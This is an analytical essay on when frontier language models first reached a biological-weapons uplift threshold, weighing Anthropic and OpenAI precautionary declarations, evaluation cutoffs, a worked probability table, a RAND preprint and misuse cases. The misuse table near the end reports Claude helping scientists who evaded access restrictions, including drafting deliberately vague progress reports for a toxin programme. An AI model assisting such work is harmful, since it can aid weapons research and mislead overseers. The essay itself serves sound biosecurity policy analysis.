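The events need not happen in this order. A cautious developer may issue a precautionary declaration before any model has the capability, and a careless one may issue it years afterwards or never. The date assigned to the capability can also move earlier as people learn more. If novices in a 2027 study completed the laboratory work using a mid-2025 model and better tools, the capability would date from 2025, although nobody could have known it then.

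Access can end when a developer fixes a jailbreak, but with an open-weight model it is permanent.

Whether a developer can rule a capability out depends on its tests as well as its model. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international group of experts, warned that rapid gains on tests made large-scale risks in near-future models "increasingly hard to rule out". A harder test might have let the developers rule the capability out again without any change to the models.

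Even so, there is a good case for calling this event the onset of a *risk*. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that even a modest increase in the chance of a biological attack should be a high priority, and cited estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that deadly amounts to 7,000 to 13,000 expected deaths. A government could reasonably act on such a chance long before anyone demonstrated the capability.

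In the same report, Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible", and thought this would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Unlike the 2025 declarations, that judgement takes the safeguards into account, so a company can make both statements about the same model without contradicting itself.

### Why the declarations do not bracket the crossing

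If the tests are valid, the threshold was crossed between the last model that the developer showed to lack the capability and the first that it showed to have it. A model for which the developer merely cannot rule out the capability does not narrow that interval, because it could be on either side of the threshold. A doctor can roughly date an infection in the same way, from a patient's last negative test and first positive one.

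Anthropic's interval begins on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together. No Anthropic model available to the public had crossed the threshold before then, because the company ruled out Sonnet 4 and its earlier models were weaker or about the same. Opus 4 does not mark the interval's end. The first model that might is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged on 1 September 2026 to have the CB-1 capability. If that judgement is right, the interval lasts just over 15 months and the declaration falls at its very start. But Anthropic called the judgement uncertain, and the threshold had been reworded between the two dates.

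OpenAI's interval begins after 16 April 2025, when the company rated o3 below High. The interval has no end date because OpenAI was still describing GPT-6 Astra's biological classification as precautionary in September 2026.

Both starting dates are uncertain. The published results for o3 did not clearly justify its rating, and on both long-form virology tasks Sonnet 4 scored above Anthropic's own cutoff for ruling the danger out. Anthropic later kept another small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at ASL-2 even though it scored 0.76 on the first of those tasks, just under the 0.8 cutoff meant to rule the danger in. If any of these decisions was wrong, models may have crossed the capability threshold earlier.

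The laboratory trial could move the earliest possible date of the crossing later. Someone who accepts Anthropic's old limit of a 2.8-fold uplift, and thinks the laboratory tasks were close enough to weapons work, could rule out Opus 4, but someone who would worry about a doubling could not. So even a sound experiment cannot set bounds on the date until people agree on how much help counts.

Anthropic's later ASL-3 labels do little to narrow the interval. By February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, and it used automated tests to make the comparison. It reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models whose safeguards were still in question. For Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, the company reused Opus 4's nine-month-old results for the planning trial and the expert red-teaming.

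### How much a declaration should change an estimate

A precautionary declaration can be evidence that a model has crossed the threshold even if it doesn't establish a latest possible date for the crossing. The evidence is weaker the more often the company would make the same declaration about a model that had not crossed it.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an outsider, before hearing from the company, thinks a new model has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold. Suppose also that the company would issue a declaration for 95% of models that had crossed it. The table applies these figures to 1,000 such models, of which 200 have crossed and 800 have not.

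| | Company declares for half of the models that have not crossed | Company declares for one in ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations for models that crossed | 190 | 190 |
| Declarations for models that did not | 400 | 80 |
| Chance that a declared model crossed | 190 of 590, or 32% | 190 of 270, or 70% |
| Chance that an undeclared model crossed | 10 of 410, or 2.4% | 10 of 730, or 1.4% |

The same declaration raises the estimate from 20% to 32% under the more cautious policy and to 70% under the less cautious one. A more cautious policy makes a declaration weaker evidence. If a company declared for every model, a declaration would leave the estimate at 20%.

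The bottom row shows that a company's silence can be more informative than a declaration, but only if the company tests its models and would disclose a worrying result. Silence from a company that runs no tests provides no information about what its models can do.

Anthropic's position in May 2025 looks closer to the middle column. Its policy required ASL-3 in doubtful cases, and it also wanted to practise with the protections early, which is a reason to declare regardless of what the model can do. But it did not declare ASL-3 for every model, and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day. OpenAI had no such rule for doubtful cases and had rated o3 below High in April, so its declaration might be stronger evidence, although its safeguards had also become ready since then.

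The two declarations are not fully independent evidence that the leading models of mid-2025 had crossed the threshold, because the two companies relied partly on the same outside testers and the same kinds of question. If the declarations were independent, and each came from a company in the middle column, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 47%, so the true figure should be lower than 47%.

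The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who began at 50% would end at 66% or 90% in the two cases, so two careful readers who agree on everything the company did can still disagree about Opus 4. The number each reaches is the probability that the model had crossed the threshold by the day of the declaration, and they can't work out from it when the model crossed.

### Errors in both directions

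The true date could be before May 2025 for several reasons. One is incomplete elicitation, where testers may have failed to get the best performance out of a model. Another is that a model can have the capability weeks or months before its public release, when the developer's staff already use it and a thief could steal it.

Other developers may also have reached this level of capability first without testing for it. When Epoch AI examined eight developers in June 2025, it found no published information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Testing by outside bodies did not make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute had tested five models in May 2024 and RAND had tested more than 30 over several studies, but these tests were less frequent than the developers' own, and some of the published results did not name the models.

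AI systems other than language models are also relevant. Epoch AI noted that specialised tools for designing proteins and other molecules might do more to increase the worst possible harm, while chatbots spread existing abilities to more people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a drug-discovery model and rewarded it for toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. Making a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules, and only a trained chemist could do much with the list. But if help to experts with chemical design counts, 2022 is a candidate date, well before either declaration.

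The true date could equally be later, mainly because the tests are proxies. Anthropic gave three reasons in February 2026 for its "significant uncertainty" about Opus 4 and its successors: it did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and it could test only harmless tasks that resembled the dangerous ones. A low threshold can also put the declaration before the true date, because a model can cross the threshold while almost every novice who uses the model still fails.

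Companies may also have reasons to declare that are unrelated to biology. Saying that a model could be dangerous may help sell it by suggesting that it is powerful, and a reputation for caution is useful with regulators and customers. No public evidence shows that such motives decided either case, and the companies also had reasons not to declare, since the safeguards cost money and annoyed some users.

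Outsiders cannot tell how these errors balance. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that developers and governments keep key evidence about attackers and their technical obstacles confidential, and that legal prohibitions limit what anyone can test. The best public evidence about novices is the laboratory trial, which suggests a later date, at least for large effects.

### The argument that the models of 2024 were already dangerous

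Brent and McKelvey think the developers made their declarations late. They claim that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* appeared as a preprint on 12 June 2025, three weeks after the release of Opus 4, and RAND issued the final version on 31 December.

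Brent and McKelvey first dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects the world from amateurs. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a review of their paper, he had no real scientific training, learned difficult chemical syntheses from the internet, and solved one unexpected problem after another. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the cell and DNA handling required to work with animal viruses. They also review past attempts to write down how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that much of this knowledge can be put into words.

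From these examples they derived a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, that a language model could explain. Then they held long conversations with the three models about one test case, recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. They judged the models' guidance accurate and argued that it would carry over to other viruses.

If the preprint is right, the capability existed by October 2024, seven months before Anthropic's declaration. The public would also have had access to it by then, because Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model. The preprint concedes that the window for better tests to make a difference "may have already closed".

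Other assessments from the same period reached the opposite conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that, as of late 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology had found no meaningful increase in risk over existing sources of information. Hooker, of the research group Cohere Labs, and her co-authors reviewed the available studies and found them immature and often speculative, with nothing to suggest an immediate risk from the models then in use. But a lack of good studies is weak evidence of safety, and Brent and McKelvey argue that the usual tests miss the danger.

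The Norwegian case fits their conclusion poorly. The Norwegian succeeded without AI, which suggests that determined amateurs can get further than sceptics think, but also that they need a chatbot less. Because no model was involved, the case cannot be used to measure uplift. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up left no manual.

The conversations have a different weakness, in that no novice took part and there was no comparison group. The two researchers knew what to ask and could tell whether an answer was right. In the laboratory trial, novices using newer models than these three often chose the wrong pieces of DNA. Giving accurate guidance to someone who can check it is much easier than helping someone who can't check it to succeed. Volunteers may be less driven than terrorists, but the trial is still strong evidence against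 the stronger claim that models could already guide a motivated beginner through the whole process.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, rejects the paper's underlying view of knowledge. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she criticises analysts who define tacit knowledge as tips that an expert could put into words, though she does not name the paper. She argues that some tacit knowledge is unconscious, and that some belongs to a team and disappears when its members separate.

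Her main example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive written protocols for a biological weapon designed in Russia. Production took five years. The staff were professionals with state funding, but they could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them. They also needed a further three years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. She adds that most assessments stop once someone has an agent, although the agent must still survive production, storage and release to become a weapon.

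Her objection is stronger for some weapons than for others. A state that wants a large stockpile must produce the agent at scale, but as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, a contagious agent copies itself once it spreads. An attacker who wanted to start an epidemic might therefore skip some of the stages that held up the Soviet factory for years.

Much of the dispute is about how to define tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* uses the RAND paper's definition, under which knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it. By that definition, a list of things that a model can explain in words contains no tacit knowledge, whatever happens in the laboratory. Experiments are needed to show whether people fail for lack of the knowledge that can't be put into words, and the laboratory trial suggests that they sometimes do. Brent and McKelvey give good grounds to distrust the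 rule-outs of 2024 and early 2025, but they do not establish that a novice could have succeeded with the models of that time.

### What misuse by scientists can date

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, contained what looked like evidence of actual misuse. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. In all five, the users had got around the company's restrictions on where people may use its models.

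| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | A classifier blocked the grant application; the group later got editorial help with its results |
| Adapting an animal virus of pandemic concern to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks |
| Finding the genes that let a family of viruses evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
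| Building a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Helped build both, largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described these cases as five blocked chats, but the classifier stopped the original request only in the first. In the others, Anthropic acted later, mostly by banning accounts. Anthropic describes everyone involved as a working scientist and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

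Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The secrecy might be a sign of one, he said, or the researchers might simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. So the cases do not provide a date for an attempted attack.

They also don't show when uplift to novices began. Uplift to a novice means that someone who would have failed now succeeds, but these people had training, colleagues and, in at least some cases, access to laboratories and live viruses. A model that drafts a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time without changing what the scientist can do. Even for the scientists, the benefit was sometimes small. The researcher working on the animal virus used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the less protected models, and Anthropic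 judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical.

More than a year after Anthropic first said it could not rule out help for novices, it said the same about experts. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the company said that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. OpenAI's seven experts had expected trained users to gain most from ChatGPT agent in 2025. Both views can be right despite the apparent conflict, because the experts were rating help with potentially dangerous tasks in general, while Anthropic's safeguards for novices concerned the re-creation of known weapons.

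Anthropic warned against reading the cases as a sign that AI-assisted biological threats were imminent. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involved an amateur, but that is not reassuring about novices. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and its classifiers already aimed to block beginners who asked about known weapons. A selection of what got past the classifiers would be expected to consist of scientists doing other work.
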